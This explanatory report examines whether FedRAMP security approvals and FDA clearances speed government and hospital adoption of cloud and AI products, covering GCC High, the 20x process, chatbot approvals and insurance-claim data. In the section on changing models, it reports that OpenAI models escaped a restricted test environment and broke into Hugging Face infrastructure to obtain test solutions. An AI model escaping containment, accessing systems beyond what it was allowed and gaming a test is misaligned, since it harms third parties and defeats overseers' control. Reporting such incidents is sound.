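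Direct authorizations are the better measure, and they are spread very unevenly across products. FedRAMP's public marketplace listed 648 products in 2026, of which 516 had at least one authorization. Those 516 had about six each on average, with a median of two. Of these, 228 (44%) had exactly one, so no second agency had reused the assessment. Excluding 28 products from a recent pilot lowers the share to 41%. Another 78 products had ten or more authorizations. The top ten products, five of them from Amazon and Microsoft, held about a quarter of all authorizations.

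Some of the products with one authorization are new, and more agencies may still adopt them. But Coalfire found a similar pattern in 2017, when more than half of the authorized services had only one or two agencies using them. Both counts may be too low, because they depend on agencies sending their authorization letters to FedRAMP. Reporting was not mandatory in 2017, according to Dave McClure, Coalfire's chief strategist for federal business. GAO examined four agencies closely for its 2019 report, and only one had fully met the requirement to prepare and submit these letters.

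Reuse can save a lot of work even when it is very uneven across products. In the earlier invented example, each separate review takes 9 months of work, while a shared review takes 12 months of central work plus 2 months per agency. Sharing therefore adds 5 months of work for a product with one authorization but saves 198 months for a product with 30. With six authorizations, the FedRAMP average, it saves 30 months. If each agency instead spent 6 months rechecking the shared result, the average product would save only 6 months.

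Nobody seems to have measured how much rechecking agencies do. McClure, who had helped launch FedRAMP while in government, said in 2017 that hesitant information officers needed to learn to trust security work done by others. More recent evidence suggests that some agencies check too little. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out the required monitoring for only three. An agency that skips this work will adopt faster but get less safety from FedRAMP.

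Neither FedRAMP's reuse totals nor GAO's 2024 report gives the number of months between FedRAMP's approval and each later agency's authorization. Without that number, the reuse figures are evidence that FedRAMP reduced duplicated work, but not that it sped up agencies' move to the cloud.

### The case of Microsoft's GCC High

A high reuse count also may not mean that approval led to wide use, because wide use can come first. The best-documented example is Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed its FedRAMP review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some anonymous.

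The Department of Justice adopted GCC High first. A third-party assessor evaluated the product, and the department did its own review. The department authorized GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it to its staff. FedRAMP's marketplace then listed the product as "in process". FedRAMP's office received the documents for its final check that April, and agencies could deploy the product before that check was finished.

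FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moved through each service and where the system encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that, according to a former reviewer, left out the details they needed. Members of the team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such material. The former reviewer also said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors Microsoft had hired, privately admitted they couldn't get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to comment.

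In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, Conrad ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work. She had approved GCC High herself, and ProPublica points out that without FedRAMP's approval she would have been blamed for a serious hack. Dropping the product would also have been costly and technically difficult.

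A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The new reviewers got through only two of the product's many services, email and Teams, and found problems in how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" but recommended approval with conditions, because "not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". After a review lasting four years and eight months, FedRAMP authorized the product on 26 December 2024, with a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

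Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and had never received the feedback in the team's summary. John Bergin, its main contact with the government on the review, conceded that the company's diagrams always lacked something, but said that FedRAMP had no standard for how to draw them. He also argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessors it approves. In *Built on Trust*, the company's public reply, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) wrote that the authorization followed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" and that such conditions are standard practice. The post criticises "recent flawed reporting" but does not discuss how existing use affected the decision. GSA defended the programme in general but did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High.

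Microsoft and the reviewers disagree about the quality of the evidence, but the order of events is clearer. Agencies adopted GCC High first, and their use of it became a main reason FedRAMP approved it. Because of this reverse causation, a researcher who compared authorized and unauthorized products in 2025 would wrongly credit FedRAMP's approval with bringing in customers that Microsoft already had.

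Recording the date of each adoption would remove part of the error, since an authorization in December 2024 can't have caused a deployment in 2020. But an expected approval can influence buyers too. The "in process" listing gave Microsoft free publicity on a site that agencies consult when shopping for cloud services. Before the authorization, Microsoft was also telling customers that they could show compliance with the high level by using GCC High. Some agencies may have bought it because they assumed FedRAMP would approve it.

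Assurance did act as a signal in this case, mainly through another agency's review. ProPublica reports that other agencies took the Justice Department's authorization of GCC High as a sign that it met federal standards. FedRAMP intended agencies to reuse assessments, but its own reviewers did not trust this one. Such reuse speeds adoption and also spreads any mistake in the first review to every agency that relies on it.

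Microsoft seems to have lost some business because the product lacked approval. Bergin complained to a Justice official that the delay was limiting the company's ability to sell it. Defence contractors, which had to use cloud products that met FedRAMP's standards, worried that they were breaking the rules. Because they were worried about a requirement, this is evidence of a gate effect, but it is little evidence of whether approval made them think the product was safer.

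Barring agencies from using GCC High until FedRAMP finished its review would have slowed the product's adoption, because the Justice Department would have waited nearly five years or bought something else. But FedRAMP could then have refused the product without disrupting anyone. Letting agencies use it during the review avoided the delay but made refusal almost impossible.

ProPublica describes the approval as highly unusual, so most authorizations probably didn't happen this way. But FedRAMP's design included a milder form of reverse causation, because popular products had a better chance of approval. The agency route required a sponsor, usually an agency that already wanted the product, and the joint board favoured suppliers that agencies were already using.

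This makes even the apparent successes hard to interpret. FedRAMP's *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services* page shows that the standard version of Microsoft's government cloud won approval in November 2014 and has since collected 97 authorizations. That looks like one assessment opening the way for many agencies. But agencies that already relied on Microsoft's office software had good reason to move to its cloud version with or without FedRAMP. (Approval didn't make it safe, either. Chinese state hackers broke into this version in 2023 and stole senior officials' emails.)

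### What would agencies have done without FedRAMP?

OMB ordered agencies to use the cloud and to use FedRAMP at almost the same time. The Obama administration's "Cloud First" policy of 2011 required agencies to choose cloud services whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective option existed, and FedRAMP opened in June 2012. Cloud services were improving in the same years, and private companies were adopting them without a similar programme. Agencies would surely have used more cloud services after 2012 even without FedRAMP, so growth alone can't show what FedRAMP contributed.

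The two orders may also have reinforced each other. "Cloud First" applied only where a secure option existed, so a reluctant agency could say that none did. A public list of authorized services made that excuse harder to use. If so, FedRAMP sped adoption by making "Cloud First" easier to enforce, which is different from persuading officials that the cloud was safe.

Without FedRAMP, large departments could have continued to review services themselves. The Justice Department reviewed GCC High and deployed it without waiting for anyone else. Small agencies have fewer security staff, so they should have gained the most from a shared review. Yet Coalfire estimated in 2017 that 60% of agencies were not taking part in FedRAMP, and found that these were mainly small and medium-sized. McClure attributed this partly to size and budget and partly to leaders who remained sceptical of the cloud or its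 security. Those leaders held back even though proof of security was available and others had paid for most of it. The signal effect must have been weak for them, unless they were using services that they didn't report.

GAO's two reports, Coalfire's figures and FedRAMP's totals all describe agencies and suppliers inside the programme. None has a comparison group, and no published study appears to have one. GAO set out to measure use, costs and complaints, and the 60% rise it reported can't support the claim that FedRAMP sped adoption. Nor can the complaints it collected show that FedRAMP slowed adoption overall, because nobody knows how long separate reviews would have taken.

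A researcher could make a better comparison using state governments and federal courts, because OMB's requirement covers only the federal executive branch. Comparing when each group began to use the same products would show whether federal agencies fell behind or pulled ahead after 2012. The result would still be uncertain, because state governments and courts differ from federal agencies in budget and in the data they hold.

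A study of how waiting times affected adoption would be more convincing. Before 2025, the effect of a product's wait would have been hard to separate from the effect of its popularity, because the joint board favoured products in demand and a determined sponsor could push for a decision. FedRAMP suddenly changed the speed of its reviews in 2025, and that change comes closer to a fair test.

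## What happened when FedRAMP approvals became faster?

In 2025 FedRAMP cut its final review of cloud services from more than a year to about five weeks, and it approved roughly three times as many services as in a normal year. It is unclear whether agencies then adopted more cloud services. Most large agencies had deployed AI chatbots before FedRAMP's new process approved any.

### Clearing the backlog

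In its end-of-year account, FedRAMP (2025) describes a programme "in crisis" in October 2024, at the start of the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly 90 services were waiting for authorization, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 that year. In December it moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Its governing board also let reviewers stop trying to eliminate all risk and concentrate on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk themselves.

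By the end of September 2025, the backlog was gone and FedRAMP had issued 144 authorizations, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*. GSA announced that the average authorization time had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. It credited FedRAMP 20x, a new process it had announced in March 2025.

The dates don't support GSA's explanation. By late June, FedRAMP had already authorized 104 services that fiscal year and was completing reviews within 30 days, before it issued its first 20x approvals in July. 20x produced 13 of the year's 144 authorizations. The typical review time of under five weeks that FedRAMP reported that July was for the old process.

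The old process got faster because more people worked on it and they had a narrower job. Only the narrower job would have made the reviews less rigorous. Because FedRAMP made both changes at once, the shorter wait can't show how much less rigorous the reviews became.

The five weeks also cover only the last step. FedRAMP estimated that the whole process took a new service two to three years. Saving about a year is a large gain, but a supplier starting from nothing would probably still have waited more than a year.

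Most services in the queue already had their first agency, so faster final reviews could do little to help products win one. The effect should appear among later agencies. FedRAMP counted 350 new reuse authorizations in fiscal year 2025, less than one per service for the roughly 500 it had approved by then. It gave no figure for the previous year, and its older totals seem to include indirect reuse, so it is hard to tell whether 350 was an increase.

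Reviewers must have reached some products in the backlog months before others, which makes a better test possible. If approval speeds adoption, the products reviewed early should have gained their second and third agencies sooner than similar products that were still waiting. FedRAMP could check this using agencies' authorization letters.

### How 20x works

The old process is known as Rev5, after the fifth revision of the federal catalogue of security controls. A supplier explains in writing how it meets each control, and an assessor checks the explanations once a year.

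20x replaces most of this with Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service should be able to do. FedRAMP says they summarise the older controls. Suppliers must back them with machine-readable evidence and, where possible, run software that keeps checking whether each statement is still true. For example, the software might inspect every server each hour and report any that accepts unencrypted connections. Some indicators are harder to automate, such as one that requires evidence that the supplier has staff and a budget for security. In the first pilot, FedRAMP accepted written statements for some indicators.

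The other major change is that suppliers no longer need an agency sponsor. This removes the problem of every agency hoping that another would pay for the first review.

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and offered approval at the low level. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, 26 suppliers sent complete submissions, twice as many as FedRAMP managed to review in that time. Dropping the sponsorship rule brought in new suppliers quickly, but the largest group sold compliance software, which helps other companies pass security reviews.

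A second pilot, for the moderate level, began in November 2025 after a government shutdown delayed it. FedRAMP limited the pilot to suppliers that had passed the first one, AI products it had prioritized, and a few types of service it considered critical, such as compliance tools. Automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Fourteen suppliers made qualifying submissions, and the first approvals came on 6 March 2026. FedRAMP concluded that the indicators were easy to adapt to the higher level, but reported that assessors were unsure how deeply they had to test.

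FedRAMP's accounts of the two pilots don't estimate how often an insecure service would pass, and the value of a pass depends on that. FedRAMP could have put some services through both the old and new processes and compared the problems found in each. The suppliers were also volunteers with modern systems and engineers available for the work, so other suppliers may take longer to get through 20x.

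### The priority route for chatbots

On 12 August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which represents agencies' technology chiefs, asked FedRAMP to put AI chatbots first, according to GSA. FedRAMP published its criteria six days later. The route was for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) required each product to

- have business features such as single sign-on and controls on who can use what;
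- keep agencies' data separate and protected;
- be available through GSA's main purchasing schedule;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months;
- show demand from at least five of the 24 largest agencies, or have the council's recommendation.

Because the rules included a condition about demand, demand influenced approval, which is the same reverse causation seen with GCC High. If these chatbots spread faster than other AI tools, their earlier popularity would explain at least part of the difference.

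The government also promoted the products it picked. FedRAMP promised their suppliers extra support after approval "to encourage adoption". In a December letter, its director, Pete Waterman, told the board that FedRAMP staff would walk agencies through the evidence (FedRAMP, 2025). Prices were close to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged an agency $1 for a year, and Google charged $0.47, according to Carahsoft, a reseller. A fair comparison would need other AI tools that were just as cheap, popular and heavily promoted, and there may not be any.

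FedRAMP planned to assess the first three chatbots itself, which it had never done before. This avoids the conflict of interest in having suppliers pay their assessors, but it also puts one small office in charge of testing a product, approving it and encouraging agencies to use it. In the same update, FedRAMP described the coming approvals as "legitimizing the use of these heavily discounted, available services", which suggests that the decision to use them had largely been made before the approvals.

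### Which came first, approval or deployment?

GSA signed government-wide deals for the three best-known chatbots in August 2025, months before any of them had its own FedRAMP approval. In the table below, the deal dates come from GSA (2025) and FedScoop, a federal technology news site. The approval dates come from FedRAMP, OpenAI (2026) and FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government*. Claude's status comes from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

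| Chatbot | Government-wide deal | Approval under 20x | Agency authorizations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Low on 9 January 2026, moderate by 27 April 2026 | 1 |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | 21 August 2025 | Low on 21 January 2026 | 2 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | August 2025 | Still in process in November 2026 | none yet |

Approval came quickly by FedRAMP's standards. ChatGPT joined the priority list on 2 September 2025 and received its first approval about four months later, even though a 43-day government shutdown interrupted the work. OpenAI had complained that the old process took 12 to 18 months. But a low-level approval allows only limited use. Google Cloud describes it as covering minimally sensitive information that is fit for public release.

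Agencies had not waited. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported deploying a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That means at least 19 of the 24. No chatbot came through the priority route until January 2026, so all of these agencies deployed one before the route had approved anything. (A few may have counted deployments from January, because their reports were not due until the 28th.)

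The new approvals therefore can't have caused this first wave, although the expectation of approval may have helped. From September, FedRAMP's website showed that ChatGPT was due for approval by early November.

These agencies may not have broken any rules, since some could have used a chatbot inside a cloud service that FedRAMP had already approved. Google told FedScoop in August 2025 that the individual features of Gemini for Government already had approval at the high level, though it was still working out how the new platform as a whole would comply. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* now lists the whole product under the company's existing high-level authorization. Microsoft sells Copilot, another chatbot Ueland mentioned, as an add-on to office software that many agencies already run in an authorized version. Agencies can also use Claude through Google's approved infrastructure without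 waiting for Anthropic to get its own approval, since Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists several Claude models.

Ueland didn't say which agencies used which chatbot, or under whose authorization. The public record therefore doesn't show how many of the 19 or more agencies relied on an approved cloud service and how many went ahead without one. If most of them used Google's or Microsoft's existing approvals, the old process helped AI spread quickly in 2025, because it had already cleared the systems that the chatbots run on. Reusing approvals would then have been a real benefit, but mainly to large cloud companies and the AI developers that sell through them. If most agencies went ahead without any approval, FedRAMP had little effect on the speed of deployment.

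The few agency authorizations in the table aren't conclusive, because agencies that use Gemini through Google's older authorization wouldn't appear under the new one, and others may not have sent FedRAMP their letters.

At least one department also allows buying before approval as official policy. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs told suppliers they could win cloud contracts without FedRAMP certification. A study that dated adoption from purchase would find no delay from FedRAMP in such cases, even if staff then waited months to use the product.

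### Has approval become a rubber stamp?

People who had worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. The Trump administration's cost-cutting left it with about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade, while it approved record numbers of products.

The reviews might have been thin. By a rough calculation, 24 people each working 1,800 hours a year on nothing else could spend 300 hours on each of 144 products. FedRAMP's earlier reviewers spent 480 hours on GCC High without finishing. Most products are much simpler than GCC High, and FedRAMP has some contractors, so 300 hours might be plenty. But the same staff were also designing 20x, running its pilot and publishing 18 sets of proposals for comment, so the real figure was probably well below 300.

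The approval rate in the first pilot looks suspicious too. FedRAMP completed 13 reviews by the end of September 2025 and approved 12 or 13 of the products, depending on which of its own totals is correct. Approving products without real scrutiny would produce that result, but so would a careful process in which the best-prepared volunteers finished first and the weaker ones were still answering questions.

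GSA replies that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves, and that FedRAMP now has stronger oversight. FedRAMP now focuses more on what suppliers do after approval. It tests every quarter whether they respond to its messages and warns that those that don't will lose their certification. Waterman argued in July 2026 that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to the government, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

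Continuous checks could well catch problems that a yearly inspection would miss. But GSA's division of labour works only if agencies do their share of the work, and critics told ProPublica that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews. GAO's findings support this criticism. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reported that GAO urged the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully carry out continuous monitoring of their cloud services.

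GSA's reply also weakens the claim that faster approval speeds adoption safely. An agency that accepts the reply has to judge the product's security itself, which takes up some of the time saved by the faster review. It will move sooner if it treats the approval as proof of security, but only because it has misunderstood what FedRAMP checked. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the White House's 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP, thinks the public also expects the programme to do more than check paperwork.

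### Approving a product that keeps changing

A one-time approval doesn't suit AI chatbots because they keep changing. Under the old process, suppliers needed permission for each significant change to an approved product. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said in 2023 that getting this permission took 4 to 12 months.

The 2024 memorandum directed FedRAMP to let suppliers make changes without asking permission each time. Under the new rules, a supplier notifies its customers of significant changes and keeps its automated checks running. When ChatGPT received moderate approval in April 2026, OpenAI's most powerful model was GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that by early August agencies could use the newer GPT-5.6 models in the same approved product.

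Those models arrived weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous cyberattack. OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the solutions to the test.

FedRAMP approval covers the security of the service around the model, not this kind of risk. That security includes who can log in, how the supplier protects data and how fast it repairs flaws. An automated check can show that a database is still encrypted after an update, but not whether the new model gives worse advice than the old one or will follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. Google similarly says that it maintains the authorization for its own infrastructure but doesn't validate the third-party models that agencies choose to run on it.

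Notification avoids holding up each new model for review, but it also makes an approval from April weak evidence about the model an agency is using in August. An agency that cares about the model's behaviour would have to test each new version itself or find someone else to do it.

Even with notification, agencies don't get everything private customers do. The approved ChatGPT is a separate version, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* notes that it lacks some commercial features. Counting the two versions as the same product would overstate how far agencies have caught up.

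### The position in late 2026

20x moved beyond its pilot stage in the summer of 2026. FedRAMP now calls its approvals "certifications" and sorts them into four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels. The new rules apply to everyone from 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the old process on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

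Few products have been fully certified so far. In early November 2026, seven had full Class A certification and one, the AI search company Perplexity, had full Class C. Another 12 had pilot certifications in Class B and about 14 in Class C, including ChatGPT. Will reported that nearly 100 more products had started the process. FedRAMP says it wants to reach thousands.

Perplexity's case also shows that use can follow approval slowly. It had a low-level pilot certification by February 2026, when FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* page showed one agency authorization and no reuse. Nine months later, its full certification allowed two agencies, GSA and the Department of Agriculture, to use it.

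FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but admits it lacks the data to show this. Outsiders can't easily check either, because in July 2026 FedRAMP stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse each authorization.

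## Do regulators' approvals of medical AI lead to its use?

Medicine has better records of use than FedRAMP, because US hospitals and doctors bill insurers for much of what they do. Those records suggest that medical AI products cleared for sale often get little use. By mid-2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 500 AI devices, but only two uses of AI had more than 10,000 claims each in a large insurance database. Buyers may respond more to evidence than to approval. European hospitals' use of new heart stents rose as results came in from American trials, but did not visibly jump when the FDA approved the stents.

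### What FDA clearance shows

A company usually needs the FDA's permission before it can sell an AI medical device in the United States. The easiest route, 510(k), requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, meaning as safe and as effective. This usually doesn't take a new clinical trial. A low- or moderate-risk product unlike anything on the market can take the De Novo route, which requires the company to show that the product itself is safe and effective. High-risk products need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence and often an expensive trial.

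*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026. Almost all of them (1,553) took the easiest route, 510(k), while 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. People commonly describe all of them as "cleared", whichever route they took. The FDA added 6 devices to the list in 2015 and 335 in 2025. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology.

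The total exaggerates how many separate decisions hospitals face about AI. Some entries are whole machines, such as Siemens body scanners in which AI handles a few tasks. A hospital that buys one may just be replacing an old scanner.

Substantial equivalence is a modest standard. The older device may itself have been cleared for resembling a still older one, so a long chain of clearances can rest on weak evidence. Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025) point out in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* that the older device often contained no AI and did a different job. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance doesn't establish that two products give comparable results. A hospital that switches between them could get a different reading for the same patient.

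Clearance also can't help a hospital choose between two products on the market, because both have it, so its signal effect should be weak. It certainly has a gate effect, since most companies can't sell without it, but nobody can observe how many hospitals would have bought a device in the months before the FDA cleared it.

### Trials behind the cleared devices

Hospitals that want more evidence than regulatory clearance will rarely find a registered clinical trial of a device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. It linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow them, rather than, for example, running the software on old scans. Most of the 34 trials measured the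 software's accuracy, and three measured patient outcomes such as death, serious illness or return to hospital.

The 2.5% figure is probably too low as an estimate of how many devices have prospective evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary didn't link to. The summaries for the 691 devices cleared by July 2023 cite prospective data for 53 of them. That is more than 34, from about half as many devices. Some form of peer-reviewed research existed for 272 of the 691. (The 2.5% is also slightly generous in one respect, because the paper's own table classes 4 of the 34 studies as retrospective.)

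The summaries for the 691 devices also included data on patient outcomes for only three, a figure that looks more reliable. An accurate tool can still fail to help patients, for example if doctors ignore it or if it finds disease that never needed treatment. In early studies, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms seemed to improve cancer detection by up to 20%. The FDA approved several such products in the early 2000s, but later research found no tangible benefit to women.

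Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not the devices help patients. Companies therefore have little reason to pay for outcome trials, even when their products are good.

Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, who co-wrote the paper, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that "clearance is the beginning of due diligence, not the end". In its article *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, he advised buyers to ask for the trial's registration number and main measure, and to ask whether the patients resembled their own and who was excluded. A third of the radiology trials excluded pregnant women, for instance. A hospital that follows this advice has to do its own assessment after the FDA clears a device, and some hospitals lack the staff for it.

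### Use in insurance claims

US doctors and hospitals bill insurers using standard codes, and the American Medical Association issues new codes for new procedures. In 2023, researchers identified the codes created specifically for recent AI products and searched for them in 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023. They found codes for 16 AI procedures, only four of which appeared in more than 1,000 claims.

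| Use of AI | Code took effect | Claims by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan | January 2018 | 67,306 |
| Detecting eye damage caused by diabetes | January 2021 | 15,097 |
| Measuring plaque in the heart's arteries | January 2021 | 4,459 |
| Measuring liver tissue from a scan | January 2021 | 2,428 |

Two of the other procedures never appeared. But the codes were new, with a median age of about a year, and use of the leading products was growing exponentially. The FDA's list has roughly tripled since then. The figures describe the early market for medical AI and aren't an estimate of use in 2026.

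Even for 2023, billing records can understate hospitals' use of the nearly 500 cleared devices, because most devices have no code of their own. A hospital that buys software to move urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, for example, typically pays for a licence rather than billing each patient. Other AI products share a code with older technology. The code for computer-assisted mammogram reading covers both modern AI and software from the 1990s. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has also paid for some AI in hospitals through a separate scheme for new technology, including a Viz.ai product that looks for signs of stroke.

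The database also consists largely of private insurance claims for people under 65, and covers around 40% of US claims by the researchers' estimate. It leaves out many of the older patients most likely to need a heart scan. The actual number of AI heart scans was therefore probably much higher than 67,306.

No newer count seems to have solved these problems. In late 2025, Kaustav Shah, a physician who co-wrote the study of industry payments, told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that there was still no good measure of how often doctors used cleared AI devices, partly because of a lack of billing codes. Hospitals' software licences and usage logs would be better evidence because they could show which products a hospital had bought and which ones its doctors regularly used.

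### Payment, workflow, wealth and suppliers

All the products in the claims study were on the market, but one appeared in tens of thousands of claims and others in none. Clearance can't explain that difference, but payment is a plausible explanation. In late 2021, Medicare set a rate of about $930 for the leading heart product, HeartFlow, when used in a doctor's office. The rate for the diabetic eye test was about $45, and some researchers have argued that clinics could lose money on each patient at that rate.

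The wait for a billing code may also have delayed use of the eye test. The FDA cleared the first such product, LumineticsCore, in 2018, but its billing code didn't take effect until 2021. Adoption would look slow in a study that counted from 2018 and quick in one that counted from 2021. Neither study could establish that payment was the cause, because insurance claims before 2021 would not have identified the product.

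A code doesn't guarantee use, since two of the procedures had codes but no claims. Use can also help a procedure get a code. Many new procedures get a temporary code, which exists mainly to collect data on how widely doctors use them. After five years, the American Medical Association reviews the temporary code and can replace it with a permanent one. This is reverse causation, as with FedRAMP's preference for products that agencies already wanted. A researcher would find that products with permanent codes are used more than products with temporary ones, partly because use had helped them get the permanent codes.

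Practical problems in clinics also matter. Studies of AI eye screening found that its success depended on patients' consent, internet speed and the lighting in the room. An FDA reviewer can confirm that a product reads good photographs correctly, but not that a clinic will be able to take them.

Wealthier areas used more AI. Median household income was above $100,000 in 32% of the postcodes with AI claims, compared with 17% for a random sample of other claims. The share in cities differed much less (89% against 87%). Rich hospitals can more easily afford new equipment, but they may also have more specialists who can judge it, so a shortage of money, expertise or both could explain the income gap.

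Ties to suppliers follow a similar pattern. Bergman and colleagues used a federal database to trace $59.3 million that makers of AI devices paid to 46,315 clinicians between 2017 and 2023, excluding research payments. Nearly all got food and drink, and fewer got consulting or speaking fees. Hospitals with at least 400 beds were 76% more likely than those with fewer than 100 to have a doctor who had received a payment, after allowing for other differences. Teaching hospitals were 34% more likely than others.

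HeartFlow paid about $2.6 million, which put it among the ten companies that paid the most. Its payments may have won it customers. But companies also pay doctors to teach others how to use a product, so wide use could equally have led to the payments. Shah told Penn LDI that the payments' effect on use was unknown. Such payments can't be necessary for sales in general, because Bergman and colleagues could match only about a quarter of the companies on the FDA's list to the payments database. They attribute this mainly to companies that made no reportable payments.

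Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. A first step would be to check whether hospitals buy more of the devices that have registered trials. Radiology has by far the most devices (1,059) but only 3 registered trials, while cardiology has 12 trials for 126 devices. The most heavily billed AI product is also for the heart. This could mean that evidence leads to use, or that good payment leads to both, since a company that expects $930 a test can afford a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues published their full list of devices and trials, so researchers with access to hospital purchasing records could compare purchases of similarly priced products with and without trials.

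### AI note-taking tools

Some medical AI needs no FDA clearance because the agency doesn't class it as a medical device. One example is AI scribes, which listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note. Shah described them as widely known and used, although he gave no figures.

AI scribes are good evidence that doctors and hospitals will adopt AI without a regulator's approval, but weak evidence that clearance slows adoption of the devices that need it, because scribes would probably spread faster than those devices under any rules. Buyers need less confidence in a scribe before they adopt it, because a doctor can correct the draft before signing, whereas nobody may notice for months that software has missed a tumour. Doctors can also judge the quality of notes within a few weeks, so they have less need for an outside assessor. And a hospital benefits from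 the time its doctors save even if no insurer pays for the tool.

Software for high-stakes decisions has also spread without clearance. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many US hospitals switched it on although the FDA had not cleared it. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. These hospitals already used Epic's records system, which made the model easy to adopt. Convenience and a familiar supplier seem to have mattered more than proof that the model worked. Hospitals adopted the model quickly, but an independent test before deployment would have been worth some delay.

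Scribes and cleared devices also use different technology. Scribes rely on generative AI, while Mesko found none in any device on the FDA's list as of September 2026, so comparing the two is partly comparing new AI with old. The clearance requirement could itself explain why the list has no generative devices. Companies may choose to build generative products for paperwork because a product that diagnoses patients would need clearance, much as Chilean officials avoided auctions because auditors checked them more closely. Measuring how slowly cleared devices spread would miss any product that a company decided not to build.

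The rules for such products are still unsettled. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. If the FDA starts to require clearance for a tool that hospitals already use, researchers could compare growth in the tool's use before and after the change with growth in the use of a similar tool that doesn't need clearance. This would test the effect of clearance on use far better than comparing scribes with scanners.

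### Evidence and delay in the market for heart stents

An older study of medical devices, Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), comes closer to separating the signal effect from the gate effect. It uses monthly prices and sales of coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart, from 2004 to 2013 at 372 US hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK.

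The US and Europe both required evidence that a stent was safe, but the FDA also required proof that it was effective, which usually meant a large randomized trial. In Europe, a company could choose among private certification bodies and usually needed only a smaller trial. By the time a typical stent reached the US market, its trials had enrolled 1,313 patients and lasted 28 months. The European figures were 280 patients and 19 months, based only on the one in five products with a published trial.

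European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents that reached the US arrived 10 months later than in Europe, and the more advanced kind, which releases a drug, arrived 17 months later. Almost a quarter of the stents that European hospitals used never reached the US.

Some of the stents on sale in Europe were also being tested in American trials, and others weren't. Hospitals could already buy both kinds, so any difference in how their use changed could have come from the new trial evidence but not from permission to sell.

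For each stent, Grennan and Town tracked the ratio of patients who received it to patients who were examined but received no stent. Over a stent's first two years in Europe, this ratio rose about 2.7-fold for stents in American trials and about 1.5-fold for the others. The share of hospitals not using a given stent fell from 77% to 58% for stents in the trials, but only from 96% to 94% for the others. Sales of the trial stents also became less volatile, as we would expect if doctors were becoming more certain of their quality.

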